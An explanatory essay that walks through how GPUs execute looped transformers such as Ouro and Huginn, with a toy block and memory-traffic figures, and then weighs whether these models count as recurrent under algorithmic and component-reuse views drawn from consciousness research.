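# How GPUs execute looped transformers, and whether the hardware facts bear on recurrence

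## Looped transformers, GPUs and the question of recurrence

A looped transformer is a neural network that applies the same block of layers several times in a row, feeding the output of each pass into the next. It is a variant of the transformer, the design behind most current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a long list of numbers called the hidden state, and sends that state through a stack of layers. Each layer transforms the state using its own weights, which are numbers set during training. An ordinary transformer sends the state through each layer once before predicting the next token, while a looped transformer sends it through the block repeatedly, so the same weights act on it several times.

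As an equation:

$$h(t) = f(h(t-1)), \qquad t = 1, \dots, T$$

Here $f$ is the block, $h(0)$ is the initial state, and $T$ is the number of passes, where a pass is one application of the block. The most important feature of the equation is that $f$ has no index, because every pass uses the same weights. If each pass had its own weights, we would write $f_t$, and the equation would describe any deep network. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *LoopCoder-v2* that no pass can begin until the previous one has finished, so $T$ passes take about $T$ times as long as one.

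People build looped models mainly to save storage, because looping gives a model the depth of a large network with the weights of a small one. In *How to Loop Your Transformer*, Ekbote, Pagnoni and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 32 passes and found that the gains from additional passes level off and then sometimes reverse.

### Two real models and a toy

In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced Ouro, a family of language models that loop their whole stack of layers. The smaller model, Ouro-1.4B, has 1.4 billion parameters, 24 layers and a hidden state of 2,048 numbers. It makes four passes, so each token goes through 24 × 4 = 96 layer executions. Training began with eight passes, but the team cut them to four after the loss, the measure of prediction error, began to spike. A small learned gate can end the computation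 after fewer passes, but the examples below assume all four. Zhu and colleagues report that Ouro-1.4B matches ordinary models of about 4 billion parameters on most benchmarks. In controlled experiments, they found that the advantage lay in combining facts. Looped and ordinary models stored facts equally well, at about 2 bits per parameter.

In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) trained Huginn-3.5B, a model that loops only its middle layers. Two opening layers process the input, a core of four layers runs repeatedly, and two closing layers turn the result into a prediction. With 32 passes through the core, the eight stored layers give 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layer executions.

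Huginn does not quite fit the equation as written. Its core receives the output of the opening layers at every pass, along with the previous state, and its first state is random noise. Neither difference matters much here. The opening layers' output stays constant across passes, so one can count it as part of $f$, which then varies from text to text but not from pass to pass. The random start is meant to train the core to settle on the same answer wherever it begins.

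A real block has tens of millions of weights or more, too many to follow by hand, so a toy block will stand in for it throughout:

$$f(h) = 0.5h + 1$$

The hidden state is a single number and the weights are 0.5 and 1. Starting from 0, the toy gives 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875 over four passes. Each pass halves the distance to 2, the one value the block leaves unchanged. Starting from 10, it gives 6, 4, 3 and 2.5. It approaches 2 from both starting points, which is the behaviour Geiping and colleagues wanted from their core.

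The toy example is too simple in one respect. Its four passes reduce to a single formula, $0.0625h + 1.875$, with no intermediate states. Real blocks contain nonlinear steps that generally rule out this kind of shortcut, so the GPU has to compute every pass.

### The parts of a GPU

The computation usually runs on a GPU, a processor that performs many small calculations at once. A host, meaning the CPU and the program running on it, directs the GPU over a link such as PCIe. The host's program starts, or launches, kernels. A kernel is a GPU program that carries out one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, or several operations fused together. Each launch creates many threads, often millions according to NVIDIA's *Programming Model*. The software groups these threads into thread blocks, which are unrelated to the transformer's block of layers. The GPU assigns the thread blocks to its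 streaming multiprocessors (SMs), the units that do the arithmetic.

The example here is the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Workstation Edition, because researchers have measured Ouro on this GPU series. NVIDIA's documents conflict slightly on how many SMs the card has. The architecture whitepaper gives 192, the count for the full chip, but also lists 752 texture units for the card at four per SM, which makes 188. NVIDIA's (2025) datasheet for the server edition lists 24,064 arithmetic cores at 128 per SM, which also makes 188. The specification table in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX Pro 6000 up close* puts the count at 188 as well. The figures below assume 188.

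Each SM has registers, which hold the numbers its threads are working on, and shared memory, a small store that all the threads in one block can use. The L2 cache is also on the chip, but all SMs share it, and the hardware mostly controls what it holds. Everything else is stored in off-chip memory, which consists of separate chips on the same card. The sizes are from the whitepaper, and the off-chip memory bandwidth is from the NVIDIA product page.

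| Part | Size on the RTX PRO 6000 | How long the contents last | Use in a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registers | 256 KB per SM, about 48 MB in all | one kernel | running sums |
| Shared memory (with L1 cache) | 128 KB per SM, about 24 MB in all | one kernel | the pieces of weights and state in use |
| L2 cache | 128 MB | until newer data replace them | whatever passed through recently |
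| Off-chip memory | 96 GB, at 1,792 GB per second | the whole run of the application | weights, caches, hidden states |

NVIDIA's data-centre chips have a similar memory hierarchy. NVIDIA's *Tuning CUDA Applications for Blackwell GPU Architecture* lists 228 KB of shared memory per SM for the B200, 126 MB of L2 cache for the GB200, and up to 180 GB of off-chip memory.

The third column matters more than the sizes for what follows. The lifetimes of registers, shared memory and off-chip memory come from NVIDIA's *Writing CUDA SIMT Kernels*. When a kernel ends, the contents of its registers and shared memory end with it. If one kernel computes a number and a later kernel needs it, the first normally has to write it to an address in off-chip memory and the second has to read it back. (The L2 cache sits in between and may well still hold a copy, in which case the read never leaves the chip.)

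### One pass of one decode step

A decode step is the computation that produces one new token for each request the GPU is serving. For example, if the GPU is serving a single request to Ouro-1.4B and has already processed some text, a decode step produces the next token for that request.

The host first launches a kernel that looks up the newest token's row in a table and copies it into an activation buffer, a region of off-chip memory for intermediate results. The copied row, $h(0)$, contains 2,048 numbers at two bytes each, or 4 KB.

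The GPU then runs the kernels of layer 1, which first rescale the state, then multiply it by three weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value, each also 2,048 numbers long. In each multiplication, a thread block handles part of the matrix. Its SM loads that part and a copy of the state through the L2 cache into shared memory and registers, then multiplies and adds, keeping the running sums in registers. It writes the finished sums to another buffer, and the kernel ends. The next kernel cannot use anything the previous one held in registers.

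The next operation is attention, which lets a token draw on the text before it. The kernel compares the new token's query with the keys of all earlier tokens and uses the scores to take a weighted average of their values. Those keys and values do not change as the text grows, so serving software computes them once and keeps them in off-chip memory, in a store called the KV cache. Without it, the model would have to process the whole text again for every new token.

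Ouro's cache has separate entries for each pass, because a token's state changes from pass to pass, and so do the keys and values that a layer derives from it. *LoopKV* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which reports on serving Ouro-1.4B on an RTX PRO 6000, explains that layer 7 in pass 3, for example, reads only what layer 7 stored in pass 3 for earlier tokens. The 24 layers each run four times per token, and each of these 96 runs stores a key and a value that together take 8 KiB, so every token takes 768 KiB. An ordinary model with the same 24 layers would need a quarter of that.

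After attention, the GPU performs one more matrix multiplication and then runs the layer's feed-forward network, which has three large matrices with a nonlinear step between them. It writes layer 1's output to a buffer for layer 2 to read. The first pass ends when layer 24's output, $h(1)$, is in that buffer.

For the second pass, the host launches the same kernels again. They read their weights from the same addresses but take $h(1)$ as input instead of $h(0)$. After the fourth pass, a final matrix turns $h(4)$ into a score for each of the 49,152 tokens in the vocabulary, and the software picks a token.

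The toy example runs the same way. A kernel reads 0.5, 1 and the current state from memory, computes the new state in a register, writes it to memory and ends. Four successive launches write 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875.

### Why memory traffic sets the pace

The state in this account is 4 KB, while the weights of Ouro's 24 layers take up about 2.5 GB, or roughly 100 MB per layer. Nearly all the data moved during a pass are therefore weights and, once the text is long, cached keys and values.

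Moving the weights takes longer than computing with them. In a decode step for one request, each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition. A weight occupies two bytes, so that is one arithmetic operation per byte. NVIDIA's datasheet for the server edition lists 120 trillion single-precision operations per second and 1,597 GB per second of bandwidth, or about 75 operations per byte, so the arithmetic units are idle most of the time. *LLM inference speed of light* (2024) gives a similar ratio, 82 to 1, for a consumer card, and concludes that bandwidth must limit any computation with only two operations per element. On the workstation card, reading 2.5 GB of weights at 1,792 GB per second takes about 1.4 milliseconds. If the weights have to come from off-chip memory, one pass takes at least that long, however fast the SMs multiply.

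GPUs generally have to reload the block's weights from memory on each pass. The L2 cache is a twentieth the size of the block, so by the time the second pass needs layer 1, the weights of 23 other layers have passed through the cache and displaced it. A later section covers the measurements.

Serving many requests together helps, because one fetch of a matrix can then serve all of them. Zhou and colleagues model the time of a decode step for a batch of $B$ requests as

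$$t(B) = t_{\text{fix}} + \frac{W_T + B \cdot D_{\text{read}}}{BW}$$

where $W_T$ is the number of bytes of weights that the step reads, counted once per pass, $D_{\text{read}}$ is the number of bytes of KV cache that one request reads, $BW$ is the effective bandwidth, and $t_{\text{fix}}$ is whatever time does not depend on bytes. $B$ multiplies only the cache term. Each request brings its own cache, and for Ouro that is no small thing: a text of 8,000 tokens has a cache of about 6 GB, more than twice the size of the weights.

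With 64 or more requests in a batch, arithmetic rather than memory bandwidth can limit the matrix multiplications, though not attention. The same is true when the model first processes a prompt, since it can handle many tokens at once. On the fastest chips, bandwidth does not always limit attention either. When Zhou and colleagues moved their attention kernel to an H100, a data-centre GPU, a version that read 17% fewer bytes per page of cache ran no faster, because delays and instruction counts had become the limit.

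### Where is the loop?

The equation at the start contains a loop, but the GPU work just described is a sequence of launches, each of which reads from memory, computes, writes to memory and ends. The host's program may not contain a loop either, since a compiler can write out the four passes one after another. The training software of Yang and colleagues similarly expands $R$ passes over $L$ layers into a schedule of $R \times L$ layers. Only the first $L$ layers have their own weights, and the rest refer back to them, so the loop remains in the schedule only as repeated references.

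So one might doubt that a looped transformer on a GPU is recurrent in any sense beyond the notation. Zhu and colleagues, for their part, accept two descriptions of such models, as deep transformers with the same weights at every repetition and as iterative refinement of a hidden state. Geiping and colleagues introduce Huginn with a remark about recurrent firing patterns in the brain. Whether their model has anything in common with those patterns depends on what "recurrent" means, and there are at least three candidates:

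- Algorithmic recurrence is a feature of the computation, in which the same function applies again to its own result, whatever hardware carries it out.
- Component reuse is recurrence in the machine, where the same physical parts work again on their own earlier results.
- Physical feedback is the most demanding of the three, since it requires physical parts that causally constrain one another in a cycle, as two neurons do when each excites the other.

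Facts about execution can bear on these differently, and a fact can easily seem important even when it has nothing to do with looping. Comparing against two other models helps avoid this mistake.

The first is the ordinary deep transformer, whose layers all have different weights. For Ouro, the natural comparison is a transformer with 96 distinct layers. It is like a version of the toy with four different pairs of numbers instead of one, and it computes a different function. Ekbote and colleagues compared looped models with small additions against a model twice as deep with separate weights in every layer. With similar training compute, the deeper model predicted text better.

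The second is the untied copy, a deeper network that stores a separate but numerically equal set of weights for each pass. Anyone could make one from Ouro by copying its 24 layers three times and stacking the copies on the originals. Its layers would need about 10 GB, compared with 2.5 GB for Ouro's, and given the same arithmetic it would produce the same outputs. The untied toy stores 0.5 and 1 at four different places in memory and still gives 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, so it differs from the looped original only in where the weights are stored.

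In an intermediate case, Ekbote and colleagues also gave each pass its own small correction on top of the shared weights, which added 1.1 to 4.3% more parameters to their 300-million-parameter models (not counting the token table). Strictly, $f$ then has an index again, though nearly all the weights in use are still the same at every pass.

An ordinary transformer with 96 different layers also runs as a sequence of launches on the same 188 SMs, with each layer's output going to memory before the next layer reads it. Running this way is therefore not peculiar to looped models. An argument that Ouro is not recurrent because it runs as a sequence of launches would have to show that nothing that runs this way is recurrent, which is a claim about what recurrence requires.

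## The view that recurrence belongs to the algorithm

Algorithmic recurrence is the least demanding of the three candidates because it places no requirements on the hardware. A computation is recurrent in this sense if it feeds its results back through the same operation, whether a GPU, a CPU or a person with a pencil carries it out.

The toy block shows why this view is appealing. Its state approaches 2 from both 0 and 10 because every pass applies the same rule, "halve the state and add 1", which halves the remaining distance to 2. This explanation doesn't depend on any facts about registers or memory. Someone working through the passes on paper would get the same four numbers for the same reason, so it would be odd to call the toy recurrent on paper but not on a GPU.

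### An indicator from consciousness research

The most careful statement of the view is in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (Butlin, Long and colleagues, 2023), which lists 14 indicators, drawn from scientific theories of consciousness, that would each make an AI system a better candidate for being conscious. The first is "input modules using algorithmic recurrence". It comes from recurrent processing theory, the neuroscientist Victor Lamme's account of conscious vision. According to Lamme, a first sweep of activity from lower to higher visual areas of the brain can pick out features of a scene without any experience of it, and conscious seeing begins when the higher areas send signals back.

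Butlin and colleagues distinguish two senses of "recurrent". The brain has what they call implementational recurrence, because feedback connections let a neuron receive input that its own earlier output has influenced. A deep feedforward network whose layers share weights has no such neurons, but it performs the same operations repeatedly, so they credit it with algorithmic recurrence only. With enough layers, such a network can mimic any finite run of a network with feedback loops.

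Their example closely matches Ouro, a deep stack whose weights repeat every 24 layers. So Ouro has algorithmic recurrence under their definition, and this conclusion doesn't depend on any facts about GPUs.

They chose the weaker reading partly for practical reasons. Programmers normally simulate neurons without giving each one its own piece of hardware, so they would have learned little about current AI from an indicator that required implementational recurrence. Lamme told them that his theory can be read algorithmically, although other researchers take it as a claim about physical structure. The choice also fits their working hypothesis, computational functionalism, which holds that performing the right computations is necessary and sufficient for consciousness. If that is true, hardware matters only through its effect on which algorithms a system can run.

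A follow-up article, *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025), also derives indicators from neuroscientific theories and uses them to adjust one's credence that a system is conscious. It cites computational functionalist theories as a notable example of those with implications researchers can check in AI systems.

The 2023 indicator is hard to apply to looped language models partly because it refers to "input modules", meaning the parts of a system that handle perception. Ouro has no separate part for this, but it loops its whole stack, so whatever processes the input is inside the loop. In Huginn, the first two layers process the input and run only once. Someone who read "input modules" strictly could conclude that Ouro meets the indicator and Huginn does not, though both plainly have algorithmic recurrence.

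Butlin and colleagues also support the indicator with an argument from time. They argue that an experience can represent change only if information about the past influences present processing. This gives little reason to distinguish looped models from ordinary transformers. Ouro's four passes all process the same token with the same preceding text. It gets information about the past through attention and the tokens it has already produced, as an ordinary transformer does.

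### Recurrence across tokens and within them

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) attributes algorithmic recurrence "in a limited sense" to older recurrent networks but denies that a transformer's forward pass is recurrent. This is true of an ordinary transformer, but a looped transformer applies the same layers repeatedly within one forward pass. The paper also leaves out what happens between forward passes.

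In *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2023) ranks the lack of recurrent processing among the strongest objections to consciousness in the language models of the time, which were almost entirely feedforward. Part of the worry is that feedforward systems lack memory, in the sense of internal states that persist over time. Chalmers replies that some forms of consciousness may not involve memory, and that recurrent language models already existed. He adds that even ordinary language models have a limited form of recurrence, because their past outputs are fed back to them as input. He then sets the challenge of building language models with "genuine recurrence and genuine memory", of the kind that consciousness requires. His challenge leaves open whether a looped transformer would qualify. He thinks it reasonable, very roughly, to give at least a one-in-three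 chance that consciousness requires recurrent processing.

His point about past outputs makes it harder to use algorithmic recurrence to separate looped models from ordinary ones. When an ordinary transformer generates text, each decode step produces a token that becomes the input to the next step, so the same function with the same weights acts repeatedly on its own results. An ordinary transformer is therefore recurrent across tokens, and Ouro is recurrent within each token as well.

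The loop through the hidden state can carry far more information than the loop through the chosen token. A token is one choice out of 49,152, so it carries at most about 16 bits. Ouro's hidden state between passes has 2,048 numbers of 16 bits each, or 32,768 bits. The KV cache also carries information from token to token, but only to the same or later stages of the stack, so between tokens only the chosen token returns to the first layer. Someone who holds the algorithm view can therefore say that looping adds a much wider feedback path, but not that it adds the only one.

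### How much the bare property is worth

*Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (Shiller, Duffy and colleagues, 2026) presents a statistical model for weighing evidence of consciousness in AI systems and animals. The model is built from 13 "stances", each with its own account of which features are evidence of consciousness and how strong that evidence is. One stance, "recurrent processing (pure)", comes close to the algorithm view. It associates consciousness with "recursive processing loops over incoming or internally generated data". A separate, perceptual stance associates it with loops that gradually refine perceptual representations.

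Ouro fits the description of the pure stance, since each pass works on data that the previous pass generated. But so does the toy, and nobody thinks that repeatedly halving a number and adding 1 is a sign of consciousness. Shiller and colleagues acknowledge that there are fairly trivial ways to satisfy every stance. Their model deals with this by treating features as evidence and not as proof. How much a feature $F$ supports consciousness depends on the ratio

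$$\frac{\Pr(F \mid \text{conscious})}{\Pr(F \mid \text{not conscious})}$$

If half of all non-conscious systems contained a loop of some kind, loops could be at most twice as common among conscious systems. Finding a loop would then raise the probability of consciousness from the model's prior of 1/6 to at most 2/7, or about 29%. This calculation uses only one feature, while the full model combines many and includes uncertainty about how they are related. Butlin and colleagues similarly suggest that algorithmic recurrence may be necessary for consciousness without making it much more likely by itself.

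The low bar is a reason to expect little from recurrence alone, but not a reason to reject the view as an account of recurrence. A bigger problem is that some lists of indicators treat different kinds of recurrence as one. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) has a single indicator called "Recursivity" that covers algorithmic recurrence, widespread recursive flows of information and re-entrant feedback loops. A looped transformer clearly has algorithmic recurrence. Whether it has re-entrant feedback depends on whether that phrase describes a computation or physical wiring.

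### What the Jacobian lens found inside looped models

If recurrence is a property of the computation, researchers should be able to detect it there. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (Wang and Reid, 2026) examines Ouro-2.6B, a larger relative of the Ouro model described above, and Huginn with 16 passes. It compares them with Qwen3.6-27B, an ordinary transformer whose 64 layers have separate weights.

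The Jacobian lens is a way of reading an intermediate hidden state in words. It starts by measuring how small changes to the state at one layer alter the state at a later layer. These effects form a matrix of derivatives, called a Jacobian, which Wang and Reid averaged over 1,000 passages of text:

$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{later}}}{\partial h_{\text{earlier}}}\right]$$

Multiplying the earlier state by $J$ estimates what that state contributes later. The model's own output matrix then turns the result into a score for each word.

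Gurnee and colleagues had earlier used this lens on an ordinary transformer. They found a band of middle layers holding concepts that the model could report in words, and altering these concepts changed its behaviour. They compared this band to a global workspace, which in one theory of consciousness is a limited store whose contents are available to many specialised processes. Wang and Reid asked whether looped models have one too, but they make no claim about consciousness.

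The researchers found a workspace in the repeated part of both looped models, but it behaved differently in each. One test used a riddle about the currency of the country shaped like a boot, which requires the model to represent Italy although the word never appears. Within a single pass of Ouro, the lens could carry "Italy" from the middle layers to the end of the pass, but it could not carry the concept from the second pass to the third, even though both passes represented it. Ouro seems to rebuild the concept on each pass. To change the concept Ouro represented, the researchers had to maintain the change through all the remaining passes, because the next pass would otherwise tend to restore the original.

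Content stays available across all 16 of Huginn's passes, but the lens and the researchers' edits worked only over a window of about two passes. Wang and Reid intervened on the input that Huginn's core receives afresh at every pass and found that the model was continually recomputing the content rather than storing it. This matters for Chalmers's challenge because a concept can stay available for 16 passes without being held in memory.

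These differences should not all be attributed to looping. Wang and Reid trace the break between Ouro's passes to its training, which scored the model's prediction after every pass and so pushed the state at the end of each pass into a form close to actual words. Huginn, which was not trained this way, shows no such break. Qwen has separate weights, but it also differs from both models in size and training.

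One result does directly reflect the shared weights. When Wang and Reid fitted lenses to different passes of Huginn, at matching distances from their targets, the lens matrices were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.9991 (1 means the same direction). The toy shows why, since one pass multiplies any small change by 0.5 and two passes multiply it by 0.25, whichever passes they are. A toy with four different pairs of weights would generally give a different factor at each step.

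None of this is evidence about the chip. Wang and Reid ran their experiments on NVIDIA B200 GPUs, but the derivatives relate one hidden state to another and, apart from rounding, would be the same on any machine that computed the same states. The lens would also give the same results for Ouro and its untied copy, because equal weights give equal derivatives wherever the weights are stored. Wang and Reid began by writing out the loop, treating each run of a layer as a separate layer in one long stack, and they could still measure the repetition.

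### Does writing out the passes remove the recurrence?

A compiler can similarly change the program itself. Suppose it turns the toy's loop into four lines of code, each of which halves the state and adds 1, so the program that runs has no loop. Someone who holds the algorithm view then has to decide whether the algorithm is still recurrent.

One answer is that the source function fixes the algorithm. The model's definition applies $f$ four times, and the compiler only changed how the machine gets through those applications. This keeps Ouro recurrent under every compiler setting, but source code turns out to be a poor guide. If one programmer writes a loop and another writes the four lines by hand, the compiler may produce identical instructions for both, and it is hard to believe that one of the resulting programs is recurrent and the other is not. Programs for ordinary transformers usually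 contain a loop as well, which steps through the list of layers. Any deep network can even take the form of a single repeated function, if the state includes a counter $i$:

$$g(i, h) = (i+1,\; a_i h + b_i)$$

Applying $g$ four times runs the toy with four different pairs of weights. $g$ is the same function each time because it contains all four pairs. If this counts as recurrence, every deep network is recurrent, and the term no longer distinguishes one deep network from another.

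The other answer is that the executed program fixes the algorithm, so a written-out Ouro is not recurrent. This has the merit of being based on what actually runs, but it means that a compiler setting could remove the recurrence from a model without changing any weight, hidden state or output. If recurrence mattered for consciousness, the compiler setting would matter too. The answer also conflicts with Butlin and colleagues' definition, because their example of algorithmic recurrence is a feedforward network with its passes already written out. And it makes recurrence a property of how a machine organises its work rather than of the algorithm, which is a different view.

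Their account of what it means to run an algorithm suggests a better version of the first answer. They write that a system implements an algorithm when it has a certain range of information-carrying states and certain dispositions to move from one to another. The test is therefore what each stage would do with any state it might receive. Given a state of 10, each of the four lines of the written-out toy would return 6. All four stages have the same dispositions, so the algorithm is still recurrent. The toy with four different pairs fails this test because a state of 10 would give different results at different stages, and putting the pairs inside $g$ does not change that.

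For a real model, $h$ in this test has to mean the hidden states of all the tokens so far, because attention at each pass uses the earlier tokens' states from that same pass. The test also needs some tolerance, because the models in which Ekbote and colleagues gave each pass a small correction would fail a strict version, even though every pass uses nearly all the same weights.

A compiler could still remove the recurrence by replacing the toy's passes with their one-line formula, $0.0625h + 1.875$, which would give the same output without producing 1, 1.5 or 1.75 along the way. Writing out the passes would not remove it. Butlin and colleagues allow that two systems can compute the same function by different algorithms, as the formula and the passes would here.

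This version also has a drawback. The untied copy passes the test as easily as Ouro does, so people who accept this version must call the copy recurrent, even though it stores four separate sets of weights. They should probably accept that, because the copy goes through the same states by the same rule, and where the numbers are stored was never part of the algorithm. The looped and untied models would respond differently to an edit, since changing 0.5 to 0.6 in one place alters every pass of the looped toy but only one pass of the untied toy. But that difference appears only when someone changes the weights, and nobody does that during a run.

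### Is a fixed number of passes only depth?

A sceptic could accept all this and still say that four passes just amount to four times as many layers. Wang and Reid report an observation by Gurnee and colleagues that a feedforward network can imitate recurrence until it runs out of layers. In the examples here, Ouro makes at most four passes. Perhaps it is just a 96-layer network in which some layers are identical, and real recurrence needs a process that can continue indefinitely.

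This objection would imply that nothing that has finished running was recurrent, because every actual run is finite. For example, an older recurrent network takes 50 steps to read a 50-word sentence, and a feedforward network with 50 weight-sharing layers could reproduce those steps.

The sceptic might reply that the older network could have read another word. That is a fair point, but it shifts the objection from the length of the run to the rule behind it, and a looped model's rule doesn't fix the number of passes either. The toy's weights are 0.5 and 1 whether it runs for four passes or forty, and users of Huginn choose the number of passes when they run it. Ouro's training settled on four, and a fifth might not improve its predictions, but the block could take $h(4)$ as input and compute $h(5)$. A transformer with 96 different layers has no layer 97 to run. The weakest case is a program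 compiled for exactly four passes, which must be recompiled to run a fifth, although the weights already contain the rule for that pass.

The objection does succeed against the stronger claim that looping a fixed number of times lets a model compute something an equally deep ordinary transformer could not. Ouro is the special case of a 96-layer transformer in which every 24 layers repeat the same weights, so an ordinary 96-layer transformer could in principle learn those weights and compute exactly what Ouro computes. Someone who cares about how a system reaches its output, rather than which functions it can compute, can still point to a real difference, because only the looped model follows the same rule on every pass.

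## The view that recurrence is the reuse of the same components

The algorithm view treats Ouro and its untied copy alike, although Ouro keeps 24 layers in memory and the copy keeps 96. That is a large difference for someone who has to build the machine, and it is central to the component view. On that view, a system is recurrent if a limited set of physical parts works repeatedly on its own earlier results.

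The argument behind the view comes from research on vision. In *Going in circles is the way forward*, van Bergen and Kriegeskorte (2020) ask why the visual cortex has so many cyclic connections when artificial networks without any recognise objects so well. Their argument that recurrence is important in physical systems depends on component reuse, though they don't define recurrence that way.

### From a loop to a row of copies

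*Deep Learning for Cognitive Neuroscience* (2019) calls a network recurrent if its connections, drawn as arrows, contain a loop. The toy block, a single unit whose output returns to its input, is about the smallest example. It has one multiplier, 0.5, and one constant, 1.

Unrolling a network in time means drawing it once for every step it takes. For the toy, this gives four drawings of the same unit, with the states 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875. The arrows run from each step to the next, so the diagram has no loop, but it still shows only one unit, at four successive times.

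Unrolling in space treats the same drawing as the plan of a larger machine, the untied toy. This machine has four units in a row, each with its own 0.5 and its own 1, and each passes its result to the next. The row produces the same four numbers, but each unit acts only once.

The distinction helps with the compiler problem. If a compiler writes out Ouro's four passes, and the instructions for every pass load their weights from the same addresses, it has unrolled the model only in time. On the component view, the unrolled program is as recurrent as the original loop.

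Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte then take one more step and drop the requirement that the copies have equal weights. *Path-Normalized Optimization of Recurrent Neural Networks with ReLU Activations* (2016) gives a precise way to put this, with a function $\pi$ that assigns a parameter to each connection:

$$\pi : E \to \{1, \dots, m\}$$

Here $E$ is the set of connections and $m$ is the number of parameters. The row of four toy units has eight connections if we count each constant as one. With weight sharing, $\pi$ assigns all four multipliers to one parameter and all four constants to another, so $m = 2$. Without it, every connection has its own parameter and $m = 8$. The eight-parameter network can compute everything the two-parameter network can, and many other functions.

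The evidence is mixed on how much this freedom is worth. Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte, citing Liao and Poggio's *Bridging the Gaps Between Residual Learning, Recurrent Neural Networks and Visual Cortex* (2016), report that certain deep image networks did about as well with shared weights as without. For language models, the loss in performance from sharing weights is clearer. In *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026) compared looped and non-looped models of equal depth and found that $r$ passes through a block are worth about $r^{0.46}$ separate blocks, so four passes are worth about 1.9. A looped model with 410 million parameters and four passes performed on par with a non-looped model with 580 million parameters, but took as much compute to train as a non-looped model with one billion.

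### Why the feedforward twin may not be good enough

A feedforward network can reproduce any finite run of a recurrent network, so Wichmann and Geirhos (2023) conclude in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* that no task strictly requires recurrence. The unfolding argument about consciousness starts from the same equivalence, but van Bergen and Kriegeskorte are interested in what it means for a system with limited resources.

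Part of their answer is that feedforward networks are a special case of recurrent ones, namely those whose recurrent connections have a strength of zero. This doesn't settle much, since Ouro is equally a special case of a 96-layer feedforward network.

Their more important point is that a recurrent network can be realistic even when its twin is far too large. The twin needs a separate physical copy of every connection for every step, while the recurrent network reuses the same connections. A network is realistic for a neuroscientist if it fits in the animal's head and finishes within the number of steps the animal has time for, and for an engineer if the available hardware can train and run it.

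The strength of this point depends on the model. Ouro's untied copy, at about 10 GB, still fits easily on the RTX PRO 6000. An untied Huginn would be harder to fit. Most of Huginn's 3.5 billion parameters are in its eight layers, so storing separate weights for all 132 layer executions would take roughly 100 GB, and 64 passes would take about twice that. Because Huginn reuses its weights, they take up the same amount of memory at 64 passes as at one.

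Reuse also makes depth flexible. Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte give the example of a recurrent image classifier that stops once its confidence reaches a threshold, from *Recurrent neural networks can explain flexible trading of speed and accuracy in biological vision* (Spoerer, Kietzmann and colleagues, 2020). With different thresholds, one recurrent network could roughly match the accuracy of three feedforward networks of different sizes, using similar amounts of arithmetic on average. However, Spoerer and colleagues ran their recurrent networks by unrolling them for a fixed maximum number of steps. The flexibility came from having the same weights and a readout at every step, so it doesn't by itself show that any particular hardware has to be reused.

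Reusing components saves parts but takes more time. *Towards a more general understanding of the algorithmic utility of recurrent connections* compared recurrent and feedforward networks on detecting whether parts of an image are connected. Recurrent networks were efficient when they had unlimited time, but fast feedforward networks could beat them under a time limit.

Wichmann and Geirhos accept most of this. They agree that recurrent networks take less memory in a computer and fewer neurons in a brain, but they treat these as differences of implementation rather than computation. They say the question being asked determines whether implementation or computation matters. So the disagreement is mainly about whether "recurrent" should describe what a system computes or how it is built. Anyone who uses it to describe how a system is built still has to say which part of the system is reused.

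### What counts as the component on a GPU?

In a brain this question hardly comes up, because a synapse both stores a connection's strength and applies it to the signal. A GPU divides the work. Memory cells hold the weights, other cells hold the state, and arithmetic units in the SMs combine the two. Each could be the "same component", and they give different verdicts on what happens within one token:

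| Candidate | Ouro | Untied copy | Ordinary 96-layer transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic units | reused | reused | reused |
| Cells that hold the weights | reused on every pass | not reused | not reused |
| Cells that hold the state | depends on allocation | depends on allocation | depends on allocation |

The arithmetic units are the most natural choice of component, since they do the computing. If reusing them is enough for recurrence, every deep network on a GPU is recurrent and the looped model is not special. All layers of any network run in turn on the same 188 SMs, and each layer processes what the SMs produced for the layer before.

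Stelzer, Röhm and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Neural Networks using a Single Neuron*, give an extreme example of this reuse by implementing a whole feedforward network with one neuron and delayed feedback loops. The neuron's activity in each successive time interval represents one layer. A control signal varies the strength of the feedback over time, which gives each layer its own weights. In a simulation with two hidden layers of 100 nodes, the neuron classified 98.49% of handwritten digits correctly. Although it works on its own earlier output throughout, it is exactly equivalent to an ordinary feedforward network under certain conditions. Much the same is true of an ordinary transformer on a GPU, where the same hardware runs the successive layers of a feedforward network.

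Time-sharing doesn't require feedback. *A Unified Framework for Reservoir Computing and Extreme Learning Machines* describes a single neuron that replaces many by processing their inputs in turn. It acts as a recurrent network with a feedback line and as a feedforward network without one, although the same neuron does all the computation in both cases.

Some chips have circuits dedicated to recurrence. *Low-Power Spiking Neural Network Acceleration with Differential Time Representation* (2026) describes an accelerator with a "recurrent path block" that feeds a layer's earlier signals back into it, alongside signals from the previous layer. On that chip, one could tell a recurrent network from a feedforward one by checking which circuits are active, whereas a GPU uses the same multiplication units for both.

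The memory cells that hold the weights are a better choice of component, because if anything on a GPU corresponds to a connection in a brain, it is a stored weight. Ouro has one set of cells for layer 7 and uses its contents on all four passes, while the untied copy has four sets and uses each once per token. This choice also fits Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte's own point that a conventional computer has to represent additional units and weights in its memory.

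Using a weight several times is not enough for recurrence. A convolutional network applies the same weights at many positions in an image, and a transformer applies its weights to many tokens of a prompt at once, but these uses happen in parallel and don't depend on each other's results. In Ouro, layer 7 in pass 2 works on a state that layer 7 helped produce in pass 1. An ordinary transformer also reuses its weight cells from one token to the next when generating text, so on this view too, looping adds only the recurrence within a token.

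Having the same cells is also a stricter condition than sharing weights in researchers' usual sense. Liao and Poggio define weights as shared if the copies start with equal values and each training update applies the sum of all their gradients to every copy. Four sets of weights in four places could meet both conditions and stay equal forever, so they would count as shared without being the same component.

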